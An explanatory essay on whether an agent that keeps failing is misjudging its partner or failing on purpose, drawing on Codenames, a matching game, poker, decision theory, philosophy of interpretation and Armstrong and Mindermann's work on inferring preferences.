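# Misjudging others or failing on purpose: how to tell what an agent is trying to do

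## What separates misjudging a partner from failing on purpose?

People work out what others are trying to do mostly by watching what they do. This is difficult when an agent keeps failing. A teammate who loses round after round may want to win but misunderstand how the other players think, or may want to lose and understand them very well. In both cases, the teammate can make exactly the same moves. Telling the two apart is partly a question for the philosophy of mind, which studies what beliefs and desires are, and partly for the theory of inference, which studies what conclusions evidence supports.

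Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, raised this question in a two-part post that he called very preliminary, beginning with *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*. His example comes from Codenames, a team word game. One player, the spymaster, knows which of the word cards on the table belong to the team and gives a one-word clue, plus the number of cards it points to. A teammate, the guesser, then picks. In the example, four words remain: "Dolphin", "New York", "Comet" and "Lice". Bob, the spymaster, says "Aquatic" for one card, to signal "Dolphin". Alice, the guesser, has a map of how closely Bob associates words, and she picks the remaining word that it places nearest to his clue. Because New York is a coastal city, her map wrongly places it closest to "Aquatic", so she picks "New York".

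Every round gives Alice new data about Bob, but each time she revises her map of his associations, it moves further from his real ones. Armstrong says that "perhaps" an observer can still describe her as trying to win with a terrible model of her teammate, rather than failing deliberately. The story so far does not settle which is true, because an observer could relabel her map as a map of what Bob does not mean, and that label would fit her play rather better.

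The case is awkward because the agent's model of its partner gets worse with each correction, which looks like using feedback to lose more reliably. A bad model that never changed would look like plain ignorance. Designers of Codenames programs want feedback to improve play instead. *Adapting to Teammates in a Cooperative Language Game* describes a 2024 agent that uses feedback from play to adjust which representation of language it relies on, so that it does better with whichever teammate it has.

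### Aims and models of others

An agent's aim is the outcome toward which it directs its choices. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker offered a way to make this more exact by defining desire and belief together. Jason Stanley quotes and examines his definitions in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. On Stalnaker's account, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

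The observer can therefore work out what the agent's choice would lead to if the agent's beliefs were true. If Alice thinks that Bob connects "Aquatic" with "New York", then her pick would win the round if she were right. If she knows that he connects it with "Dolphin", she can expect her pick to lose, and losing begins to look like her aim. But this procedure requires knowing her beliefs, and Stalnaker's definition of belief depends on her desires, which the observer is trying to infer. Stalnaker loosens this circle by adding that, under optimal conditions, a person has a belief only if it is true, much as the rings of a tree indicate its age. On his account, what a belief is about therefore depends on its causes as well as on the actions it leads to.

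A model of others is any part of an agent that predicts what a teammate or opponent will do, means or knows. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of how AI programs make such predictions, defines a model as a function. The function takes in some part of the observed history of interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, goals or general style of play. The agent can then use the prediction in its own planning, but the definition doesn't specify the goal of that planning. An accurate prediction of Bob is equally useful to a guesser whether the guesser wants to find his card or avoid it.

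Mistaken modelling is trying to succeed while relying on a wrong model of others. Deliberate failure is choosing actions because one expects them to fail at the apparent task. Expecting an action to fail does not by itself make the failure deliberate. A chess player in a hopeless position may launch an attack that she expects to fail, but she is still trying to win if she chose it because nothing else offered any chance.

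### The matching game

Codenames has too many words for exact calculations, but a much smaller game has the same ambiguity. An agent and its partner each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice, and they succeed if the choices match. The partner chooses left 90% of the time, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds.

Agent M wants to match its partner but wrongly believes that the partner plays left only 10% of the time. It chooses right, expecting to match in nine rounds out of ten. Agent D wants to mismatch and correctly believes that the partner plays right only 10% of the time, so it also chooses right. Both agents therefore match the partner in 10% of rounds. If neither ever changes its belief, M and D make the same choice in every round.

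Setting the two possible beliefs against the two possible aims gives four agents:

| Aim | Believed share of left | Choice | Rate of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 90% (correct) | Left | 90% |
| Match (agent M) | 10% (wrong) | Right | 10% |
| Mismatch (agent D) | 90% (correct) | Right | 10% |
| Mismatch | 10% (wrong) | Left | 90% |

Reversing either the belief or the aim flips the choice. Reversing both flips it twice and leaves it unchanged, which is why M and D make the same choices. The agent in the bottom row is trying to sabotage the team but has a false belief, so it serves the team as well as a loyal, well-informed partner would. M expects to match 90% of the time and D expects to match 10%, but the record of play doesn't show this difference because it contains only their moves.

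### Other ways to fail

Three more kinds of failure can pass for either of these: inability, low effort and random error.

Suppose the agent wants to match and knows the partner's habits, but its left button is stuck. It plays right every time and matches 10% of the time, like M and D. This is inability, and the oldest discussion of how it differs from deliberate failure is in Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, which is available in translation from the Perseus digital library. Socrates asks who is the better runner, the one who runs slowly on purpose or the one who cannot help it. Hippias chooses the one who does it on purpose, and he gives the same answer for the wrestler who lets himself be thrown and the archer who means to miss, because each could have done well. This holds for skills, since failing on purpose requires the ability to do otherwise, but when Socrates extends the argument to justice,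 it implies that the good man is the one who does wrong voluntarily, which neither he nor Hippias can accept. Plato also puts everyone who fails involuntarily into one class, which is too broad here because it combines inability with misjudgment. An archer with a weak arm and an archer who, like M, has misjudged the situation may both miss, but telling them about the wind would correct only the second archer's aim.

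People also tie doing something on purpose to being able to do it. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) reports experiments by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe on what people mean when they call an act intentional. In one, 141 students read about a novice at darts who hits the triple 20, a very hard throw, and then misses badly on his second try. Most (77%) agreed that he wanted to hit it each time, but only 16% said that he hit it intentionally. When the novice hit it twice in a row, 55% said that the first hit was intentional. In another experiment, 132 students read about a man who tossed a coin and wanted it to land on tails. When he also had the relevant belief, 81% said that he tried to make it land that way. Only 3% said that he did so intentionally when he had no special skill with coins, compared with 76% when he did. People therefore distinguish trying to do something from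 doing it on purpose. These experiments did not test failure, but if the same distinction applies, a player who wants to lose, picks at random and happens to lose has not failed on purpose, whereas D has, because D knows which choice will fail.

In *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, Chandrashekar repeated another of the Malle and Knobe studies, in which participants rated how intentional various acts were. With samples of 46 and 817 people, he again found high agreement. This supports the idea that people share a concept of intentionality, though it does not retest the dart or coin experiments.

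Low effort is harder to separate from deliberate failure, and the standard example comes from sport. At the 2012 London Olympics, officials disqualified four women's badminton pairs after matches full of basic errors. According to the BBC's *Olympics badminton* (2012), the longest rally in the first game between a Chinese and a South Korean pair lasted four shots. Both pairs had already qualified for the knockout rounds, and both knew that the winners would next meet another strong Chinese pair. They were accused of wanting to lose to get a better draw. Yu Yang, one of the Chinese players, said they were saving energy for the next day. The officials did not have to choose between these explanations, because the formal charge, "not using one's best efforts to win", covers both. The explanations still differ, because a player saving energy would accept a win that took no effort, while a player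 seeking the easier draw would refuse it.

The matching game shows the same contrast. Suppose a match is worth *v* to an agent that knows the partner's habits, and the effort of reaching for the left button reduces the payoff by *c*. Left then brings 0.9*v* − *c* on average and right brings 0.1*v*, so the agent plays right whenever *c* is greater than 0.8*v*. Its record is then the same as that of M and D, though it neither wants to fail nor misjudges the partner. Moving the left button close enough to bring *c* below 0.8*v* would make the agent play left.

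Random error means a slip between choice and action, or a choice with no reason behind it. Albrecht and Stone point out that a modeller who assumes that the other agent always acts the same way in the same situation rules out both deliberate randomising and mistakes, which human agents often make. In the matching game, slips have a milder effect than M or D does. An agent that means to play left but plays right by mistake in a share *s* of rounds succeeds at a rate of 0.9 − 0.8*s*, so it matches half the time if it slips half the time. To get down to 10% it would have to slip in every round, which would no longer be random error. Luck can still mislead the observer over a short run, since an agent tossing a fair coin will match at most once in ten rounds about 1% of the time.

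Most deliberate failure serves a further aim. If the accusation against the badminton pairs was right, they tried to lose a match to improve their chances of a medal. In a poker example that Armstrong discusses in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Alice may want to lose a hand because she wants Bob more than she wants the money. An observer who can't find anything an agent would gain by failing has some reason to doubt that it is failing on purpose, but only a weak one, because the gain may not be visible.

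### Why the answer matters

M and D call for opposite treatment. If M is told that the partner favours left and believes it, M switches to left and its success rate rises from 10% to 90%. Telling D the same thing changes nothing, because D already knew it. Information can even do harm, because it helps an agent pursue whatever aim it has. Correcting the misinformed saboteur in the bottom row of the table lowers its success rate from 90% to 10%.

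Rewards have the opposite effect: they can change D's choice but not M's. Suppose a mismatch is worth *d* to D and someone offers it *r* for every match. Left then brings D 0.9*r* + 0.1*d* and right brings 0.1*r* + 0.9*d*, so D switches to left once *r* exceeds *d*. The same offer gives M more reason to keep choosing right, since M is convinced that right is the way to earn it. If no acceptable reward is large enough, D should be left off the team. The Olympic officials chose exclusion. Some of the players instead blamed the incentive created by a new round-robin stage, where, unlike in a straight knockout, losing could lead to an easier opponent.

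Codenames programs show how much a partner like M can gain from information. In *Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024), Bills, Blaylock and Archibald paired programs that store words as points in a space, with related words close together. An ordinary spymaster program assumes that the guesser uses the same map of words as its own. The best of these spymasters won 92.6% of games on average with guessers whose maps came from the same set of four, and 71.8% with guessers whose maps came from outside it. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar drop among programs from a 2019 AI competition. Mismatched maps can explain these losses without any wish to lose. Bills and colleagues then built a spymaster that considers several possible maps, updates its confidence in each after every guess and allows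 for some noise. It won 87.2% of games with the unfamiliar guessers, though it did somewhat worse than the best ordinary spymaster with the familiar ones (86.0%).

Alice's seat was the harder one. With unfamiliar spymasters, the best learning guesser won only 53.4% of games, while the best non-learning one won 70.6%. Bills and colleagues suspect that the guesser gets a weaker signal because each clue carries information about both the board and the spymaster. So a partner that keeps failing after plenty of feedback may still be an M, and a team that drops it as a D would then lose a partner that was trying to help. Evidence that could tell the two apart may come from how a partner behaves when circumstances change, how its internal parts work, how it learns after a failure, and what it says about itself.

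## Can behaviour alone tell the two apart?

M and D make the same choice in every round, so a record of their play can't show an observer which is which. A more varied record might help, depending on what the observer assumes about how an agent's aim leads to its actions. Behaviour can show whether an agent is trying to succeed or fail if the observer assumes that the agent always does what it expects will best serve its aim, but no amount of behaviour is enough without some assumption of this kind.

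### One hand of poker

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, illustrate the problem with a poker game. Alice and Bob each combine two hidden cards with five shared ones. Alice has a full house of kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, one of the 990 pairs he could have, but he has been betting very confidently.

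Alice can call, in which case they show their cards and the better hand wins, or she can fold and let Bob take the pot. She will think his hand is worse than hers if she goes by the cards, but better if she goes by his manner. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot.

| What Alice wants | She thinks Bob's hand is worse | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
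|---|---|---|
| Money | Call | Fold |
| To let Bob win | Fold | Call |

Alice's call rules out two of the four combinations of belief and aim. Either she wants the money and trusts the cards, or she wants to lose and trusts Bob's confidence. We can't tell from her call alone which belief or which aim she has.

Watching other hands may not settle the question either. Armstrong points out that if Alice wants Bob, she might have played to win earlier in the evening because he would enjoy a final victory more against a strong opponent. Letting her raise as well as call or fold would give the observer more evidence, but it would also allow more ways for her to predict Bob's reaction and more mixtures of motives. This is a reason for caution rather than a proof, since Armstrong doesn't show that the new possibilities always offset the new evidence.

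### An agent that maximises expected value

Suppose now that the observer can offer the agent any choice, and may assume that it always picks the option with the highest expected value, given its beliefs. Decision theorists have studied this situation closely because they hoped to infer people's beliefs from their bets. The more readily someone stakes money on an event, the more likely she must think it is. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, one can describe the agent as maximising expected utility with a particular set of probabilities.

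Bets can mislead an observer about a bettor's beliefs if money is worth more to her when the event she bets on happens than when it doesn't, which economists call state-dependent utility. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) examines a case that Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her, and an observer wants to learn from his bets what he thinks of her chances. He thinks they are even, but if she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much, including money. A dollar staked on her survival is therefore worth 0.5 to him, and a dollar staked on her death 0.25. An observer who overlooks this will conclude that he gives her two chances in three of surviving. Mr. Smith's choices meet all of Savage's conditions, so the observer can't detect the mistake from them. In another version, money would mean nothing to him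 after her death, so he would see no point in betting on it, and the observer would conclude that he thinks it impossible.

Drèze traces the problem to expected utility's multiplication of each probability by a value. Choices depend only on the product, so probabilities and values are "jointly, but not separately, identified". A probability of 0.1 with a value of 9 affects choice exactly as a probability of 0.9 with a value of 1 does.

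In the matching game, suppose one agent correctly believes that the partner plays left 90% of the time, and values every match at 1. It expects a payoff of 0.9 from playing left and 0.1 from playing right. Another agent believes that the partner plays left only 10% of the time, but values a match on left at 9 and a match on right at 1/9. It expects 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 from left and 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1 from right. The two agents play the same way, and would still do so if the observer multiplied the stakes on either side by any factor.

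Baccelli gives the general recipe, which he credits to the economist Edi Karni. Let π(*s*) be the agent's probability for state *s* and *u* its utility in that state. Choose any positive number *a*(*s*) for each state, and define

- new utility in state *s* = *u* / *a*(*s*)
- new probability of *s* = π(*s*)*a*(*s*) / Σπ(*t*)*a*(*t*), where the sum runs over all states *t*.

Multiplying the new probability by the new utility cancels *a*(*s*). This leaves the old product divided by a constant that is the same for every option, so the ranking of options does not change.

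This recipe also produces a double for M. Take an agent that knows the partner plays left 90% of the time, but values a match on left at only 1/9 and a match on right at 9. It expects 0.1 from left and 0.9 from right, so it plays right and usually fails. It accepts the likely failure because it values a match on right so highly, not because it has misjudged the partner or wants to fail. So even if the observer can assume perfect maximisation, offering bets at different stakes will not show whether M's model of its partner is wrong.

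The recipe cannot turn M into D, though. A probability is never negative, so *a*(*s*) has to be positive, and dividing by a positive number can make a match matter more or less but can't make a mismatch the better result. M and D play alike for another reason. Compare what each of them expects from switching from right to left:

| Agent | If the partner plays left | If the partner plays right | Total |
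|---|---|---|---|
| M | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| D | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.8 |

When the agent doesn't know the partner's move, only the total affects its choice, and the totals are equal. If it knows that the partner is playing left, the other column no longer matters, so M plays left and D plays right. A test that reveals the partner's move is therefore useful, because the agent's preference then shows the direction of its aim.

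In another of Baccelli's variations, an aim does reverse. Mr. Smith thinks his wife has a two in three chance of surviving, and if she dies he will give up worldly things and prefer less money to more. A bet that pays him a dollar if she dies is then worth −1/3 to him, which is worse than no bet. Anyone who reads his bets as probabilities must conclude that he considers her death less likely than an impossible event, which no set of probabilities allows. The reversal violates Savage's third postulate, under which someone who prefers one sure outcome to another must still prefer it given any event that matters to his choices.

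Beliefs can also be separated from the size of values in other ways. Drèze describes a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. The sailor can take on a volunteer crew, which makes losing the mast less likely, or wait for the next day's forecast, which changes the odds of meeting the storm. Because these options change the probabilities but not the value of each outcome, his choices among them can provide information that his bets don't. But Drèze needs both the crew and the forecast to separate the sailor's three possible outcomes, and he grants that many situations won't meet his conditions. In the matching game, the agent has no influence on the partner, so only new information could help.

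The formal literature is divided on how much choices can reveal about an agent's beliefs. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) gives foundations for utilities that depend on events, but the accompanying probabilities are not unique. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two axiom systems, one of which guarantees unique probabilities while the other depends on an auxiliary probability that the theorist picks arbitrarily. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices, such as preferences about hypothetical situations. If he is right, behaviour alone can't always determine an agent's beliefs, even when the agent is perfectly rational.

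*Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that descriptions which yield the same preferences can still differ psychologically, so two descriptions can agree on every choice without being equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the probabilities and utilities a theorist derives from someone's preferences need not be her actual beliefs and desires, though they may be the best explanation of what she does. This psychological difference matters in practice because M would gain from learning the partner's habits, while the long-shot player already knows them.

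Machine-learning researchers face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone do not determine the agent's rewards, its beliefs and how much it discounts the future. Beliefs are easier to recover when the observer can treat the reward as known, as in the paper's example of a server who earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The observer cannot do this when the server may be losing on purpose. Someone who assumed that a server losing on purpose wanted to win would conclude that he had very strange beliefs about his serve.

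### When the planner is unknown

So far the observer has known how the agent chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that every inverse reinforcement learning method has to assume some link between an agent's reward function and its policy, the simplest being that the policy is optimal. More realistic assumptions can leave more of the reward function undetermined. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study agents that discount the future as people seem to, giving extra weight to the near term. They find that such an agent's behaviour generally reveals too little about its reward function to determine the best policy for it.

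Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption altogether. In their setup, a reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner *p* takes in a reward function and returns a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and false beliefs. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The observer would therefore learn nothing from further watching, and the remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

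Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy. They prove it in one line by choosing a planner that returns the policy π whatever reward function it receives. An agent that always plays right might then want to match, to mismatch or to do something unrelated, such as end world hunger, if its planner ignores the aim. They compare this with David Hume's claim that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

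An assistant who wanted to serve the agent could do badly whatever policy it followed. Its regret is the gap between the value it achieves and the best achievable value, both measured by the agent's real reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 proof by Everitt and colleagues that, for every policy the assistant could follow, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. In the referees' reports that the machine-learning conference NIPS published under the title *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one referee judged that this part of their paper added little to Everitt's result and advised them to give more emphasis to their findings about simplicity.

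A planner that ignores its input may look like a cheat, but they also have a way of splitting the policy that keeps the planner sensitive to the aim. Let −*p* be the planner that does for any reward function what *p* would do for its negative. Then

(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The pair (−*p*, −*R*) gives the same policy as (*p*, *R*) but has the opposite aim. D wants to mismatch and picks the best action for doing so, so its double wants to match and always picks the worst action for doing so. If the observer shows them the partner's move, both mismatch. If the observer offers them money to match, they still act alike, because the double's attitude to money is also reversed and its planner cancels that reversal. They act the same way in every possible situation, so no test of behaviour can separate them.

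M also has a double, an agent that behaves the same way but wants to mismatch and always chooses the action that serves that aim worst. M and D still behave differently once they see the partner's move. But if an observer then sees the agent mismatch, the agent could either want to mismatch or want to match and always choose the worst action for doing so.

### Does simplicity help?

Nobody would take the backward planner seriously, and the natural reason is that it seems needlessly complicated. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a thing by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. They then prove that three pairs, which they call degenerate, fit any policy. For an agent that always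 plays right, the pairs are these:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner plays right whatever the aim.
- The agent wants only to play right, and its planner takes whatever brings the most reward at once.
- The agent wants only to avoid playing right, and its planner takes whatever brings the least reward at once.

These pairs are also among the simplest. Take the simplest pair that fits the policy. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. A short program can then turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input. If this adds at most *c* bits, no degenerate pair is more than *c* bits longer than the simplest pair. The same reasoning applies to doubles. One short step turns (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) and the same step turns it back, so their lengths differ by at most *c*.

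Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results, but only for programming languages in which these steps are short. They argue, but don't prove, that any reasonable language meets this condition. One could design a language that doesn't, such as one that writes the true pair as a single symbol. The size of *c* also matters. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of 20 bits makes one explanation about a million times as probable as another, so Occam's razor could still help choose between them. A NIPS referee had a similar worry about an earlier version of the proof, in which the constant could be large.

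According to their appendix, the razor still fails if it counts running time as well as length. A planner that ignores its input takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The other two degenerate pairs would normally be slow, because the planner has to check every action against the policy, but it can skip these checks if it has access to the reward function's code.

The last step in Armstrong and Mindermann's case is that the sensible pair, the one people would accept as describing the agent, is more complex than the degenerate ones. For this step they offer arguments and a conjecture. A sensible pair has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such details. People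 also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgments, so behaviour doesn't seem to determine a single answer. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple way to infer aims from behaviour for a very long time without finding one. The same referee had called this step a strong assumption without justification, but found the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing.

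### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that the argument would defeat Occam's razor in physics too. Physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and degenerate splits are just as easy to make. One has empty initial conditions and a single law that everything happens exactly as it did. Another puts the whole history into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both can be written using the shortest description of the history, so both are at most slightly longer than the best physical theory. Few philosophers of science would conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

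Kokotajlo also found a gap in the conjecture. The arguments for it show that the sensible pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex as well. They don't show that the sensible pair is longer than the shortest way to produce the policy, which might be to run the true planner on the true aim. In that case the degenerate pairs would contain the sensible pair and be slightly longer, so a search for the simplest explanation would find the right one. Kokotajlo did not believe that Occam's razor was enough, but he thought the arguments against it were weak.

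Armstrong replied that physicists only have to predict events, which is like learning the policy, and the razor may be good enough for that. Splitting the policy into a planner and an aim is a further step. With unlimited data and reasoning power, a physicist would be finished, but an observer would still have to choose a split. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need a split, to work out what would have happened if things had been different. If the only law is that the actual history happens, then changing the initial conditions changes nothing, and publishing the nuclear launch codes would have been harmless. Another participant suggested that a good predictor needs no split for this, because one can give it the imagined event and have it predict what comes next.

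Another commenter pointed to a difference that seems more important. Physicists see the same laws act on new conditions at every moment, so they have many examples to learn from, while an observer of an agent sees only one planner pursuing one aim. To learn about the planner in the same way, the observer would have to see it pursue other aims. The observer could ask a person to try to lose for a while, but this would help only if the observer assumed that she was really trying to lose.

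Armstrong also defended the conjecture. He expected the sensible pair to be longer because it contains information about where the agent goes wrong and by how much, while the degenerate pairs contain almost none. Kokotajlo replied that this argument assumes its conclusion, because if the sensible pair is the shortest way to produce the policy, the information about biases adds no length. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but he saw the lack of a known simple way to get from the policy to the biases as evidence against it. That evidence is fairly weak, since, as Kokotajlo said, physicists haven't finished their search either. The conjecture is still open.

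The result about doubles doesn't depend on the conjecture. Kokotajlo answered that a razor which can't reject a theory with two cancelling inversions would be useless everywhere. In physics, though, such a theory makes all the same predictions, and nobody needs to use half of it alone. Someone observing an agent does want to take the aim out of the pair and act on it. To help D, they have to know whether to arrange a mismatch or a match, and the right choice for D is the wrong one for its double. The razor might favour D slightly, because its double needs an extra minus sign. But the length of each description depends on the programming language, and D would need the extra sign in a language that took backward planning as basic.

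The theorems are less of an obstacle to choosing between M and D than they may seem. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves say that in practice one could tell what Alice wanted by watching her play when she knew Bob's hand, though they add that people bring huge normative assumptions to such a judgment. The assumption here is that an agent who can see its partner's move will do what serves its aim. This is a fairly weak assumption, since the agent may still be wrong about everyone's habits and bad at long calculations. But behaviour can't confirm it, because whatever the agent does, its double would have done the same.

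## What must an observer assume before reading an agent's aims?

Even if an observer assumes that an agent acts to serve its aims, the observer has to know the agent's beliefs to infer its aims, and its aims to infer its beliefs. Philosophers have proposed several ways to break this circle. Each adds an assumption about what agents are like, and they can lead to different conclusions about whether a player who keeps losing is misjudging others or failing on purpose.

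### Ramsey's gambles

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey proposed a way to infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences. He assumed, as a useful approximation, that people do whatever they think most likely to get them what they want. The method starts with something the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as whether a coin lands heads. Suppose the agent prefers one prize to another. The observer offers it a choice of two bets. One gives the better prize on heads and the worse on tails, and the other does the reverse. If the agent has no preference between the bets, it must think heads and tails equally likely. To learn this, the observer needs to know which prize the agent prefers, but not how strongly.

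The coin can then measure how much the agent wants things. Take four outcomes with utilities U₁ to U₄. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a gamble that gives the first outcome on heads and the fourth on tails, and one that gives the second on heads and the third on tails. MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, set out the algebra. Every outcome has a probability of 0.5, which cancels, leaving

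U₁ + U₄ = U₂ + U₃, and therefore U₁ − U₂ = U₃ − U₄.

The agent values the step from the second outcome to the first as much as the step from the fourth to the third. With enough equal steps, the observer can build a scale of utility and use it to measure the agent's other beliefs. For example, if an agent that wants to match its partner is indifferent between playing left and a lottery with a 10% chance of a match, it must think that its partner plays left 10% of the time.

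This method can separate M from D. Suppose the observer lets the agent trade its turn for a lottery that produces a match with probability *q*. M thinks playing right gives a 90% chance of a match, so it accepts the lottery only if *q* is above 0.9. D thinks playing right gives a 90% chance of a mismatch, so it accepts only if *q* is below 0.1. M would therefore accept a guaranteed match, which D would refuse.

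The method can also identify the long-shot player, who knows the partner's habits but values a match on right 81 times as much as a match on left. That player would give up a certain match on left for a 50% chance of a match on right, while M would not. But to offer this choice, the observer must control the partner's move or ask the agent to imagine it.

Ramsey's method assumes that the agent picks what it prefers. An observer using it would therefore wrongly conclude that D's double, which always picks the worst way of serving its aim, wants to mismatch. This assumption is a bigger problem here than Ramsey's idea of a proposition that the agent doesn't care about in itself, which philosophers have often questioned.

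### Charity

Ramsey also assumes that the agent understands the gambles. An observer who doesn't know the agent's language can't be sure what it thinks it is choosing between. The American philosopher Donald Davidson addressed this problem in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974). He argued that the observer can't start with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs and intentions, and so must work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together. He used decision theory as a model for doing this. Rabinowicz writes in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation* that a meeting with the philosopher Stig Kanger later led Davidson to modify his theory, and that it still faces serious difficulties.

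Davidson's extra assumption is the principle of charity. *Radical Interpretation* (David Lewis, 1974) quotes him as looking for a theory that finds a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by the observer's own standards. Davidson later called "charity" a misnomer, because he did not mean kindness. In his view, nobody can have a belief about something, even a false one, without many true beliefs about it. M can be wrong about how often its partner plays left only if it is right about many other things, such as what a partner is and which side is left. Charity therefore allows for M's mistake, as long as the observer doesn't treat all of M's beliefs as mistaken.

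An observer who applied charity to a losing player would first try to describe it as wanting to match and knowing its partner's habits. But a consistent player of that kind would play left, and this one plays right. The observer has to give up one of Davidson's three requirements:

- M is consistent and wants what teammates normally want, but its belief is false.
- D is consistent and its belief is true, but it wants the team to lose.
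- D's double has a true belief and a normal aim, but it acts against its aim every time.

Charity about beliefs favours D, and charity about aims favours M. Putting consistency first rules out the double, but it doesn't help the observer decide between M and D, since both choose sensibly given what they believe and want. The observer would need to know whether a false belief is a worse fault than a bad aim, and Davidson's formula doesn't rank them.

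### The errors we would make ourselves

Richard Grandy proposed a different principle, the principle of humanity, in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, which says the observer should attribute the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". So if the circumstances would have misled us, we should expect the agent to be wrong too.

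This makes the agent's history important. Suppose it has seen either its present partner, who favours left, or only an earlier partner, who favoured right. Suppose also that it either has something to gain by losing or doesn't. The principle then gives four results for an agent that plays right:

| Partner the agent has seen | Gains by losing? | What we would do in its place | Agent that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
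| Earlier one only | No | Play right, expecting to match | M |
| Present one | Yes | Play right, expecting to mismatch | D |
| Earlier one only | Yes | Play left, expecting to mismatch | Neither |
| Present one | No | Play left, expecting to match | Neither |

If the agent has seen only the earlier partner and has nothing to gain by losing, charity about beliefs still favours D, because D's belief is true. But humanity favours M, because the evidence supports M's false belief. D would have no evidence for the true belief, and we wouldn't hold it in D's place.

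If the agent has seen only the earlier partner but would gain by losing, neither description fits perfectly. Under M, the agent would have to care more about the team than about its own gain, which is easy to understand. Under D, it would have to know the new partner's habits without having seen them, which is harder to explain.

The most difficult case is an agent that has seen its current partner play and has no visible reason to lose. Suppose it saw ten moves, nine of them left. Those moves are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as probable if the partner plays left 90% of the time as if it plays left 10% of the time. Almost anyone who began with M's belief would have dropped it by then, so M would have to be ignoring clear evidence, and D would have to be hiding a motive. To choose between these explanations, the observer would need to know how often people ignore feedback and how often they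 hide their motives. The principle of humanity doesn't provide either frequency.

### Lewis's constraints

Lewis combined several of these ideas. He imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and the inside of his brain, and wants to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. He was asking how the physical facts determine the mental ones, rather than how anyone could find them out in practice. He proposed six principles, four about Karl's language and two that bear directly on M and D.

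Under the rationalization principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, his action should have the highest expected utility. M and D both meet this condition.

Lewis's version of charity is close to Grandy's principle. The observer should assume that Karl roughly shares their way of learning from evidence and their basic values. Their beliefs can then differ because they have seen different things, and their desires can differ because their beliefs do. This makes it harder to attribute a bad aim without explaining it. If D has ordinary basic values, its wish to mismatch must come from some further belief, such as that losing now will bring an easier opponent later. The observer has to identify that belief if they call the player D, or what misled the player if they call it M.

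Lewis did not want observers to apply this too strictly. Training can change how people learn and what they value, and Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation. M could have judged the partner from three rounds and never reconsidered.

Under one of the principles about language, people's beliefs should normally show in what they could be prompted to say, unless they have a special reason to deceive or keep secrets. The player, D, may well have such a reason, so the observer needs some idea of D's aim before deciding how far to trust what D says about its beliefs.

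According to Lewis, these principles get their authority from common sense. Belief and desire are ordinary concepts, defined by many platitudes about how people's beliefs, desires and actions normally fit together. To have a belief or a desire is to have a state that more or less fits these platitudes. If this is right, understanding what an aim is includes assuming that agents tend to act on their aims. Lewis's argument is only as strong as this account of the concepts, and it can't by itself show whether M or D better describes a particular player.

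### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong reaches a similar view in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. People could learn whether Alice wanted money or Bob from how she responds when he flirts with her, or from what she tells her closest friends, but only by relying on assumptions about how people behave. The impossibility theorem implies that an agent could want love and yet act exactly like a money-seeker in every situation. Armstrong considers this agent perfectly plausible, but says it isn't human according to our models of humans.

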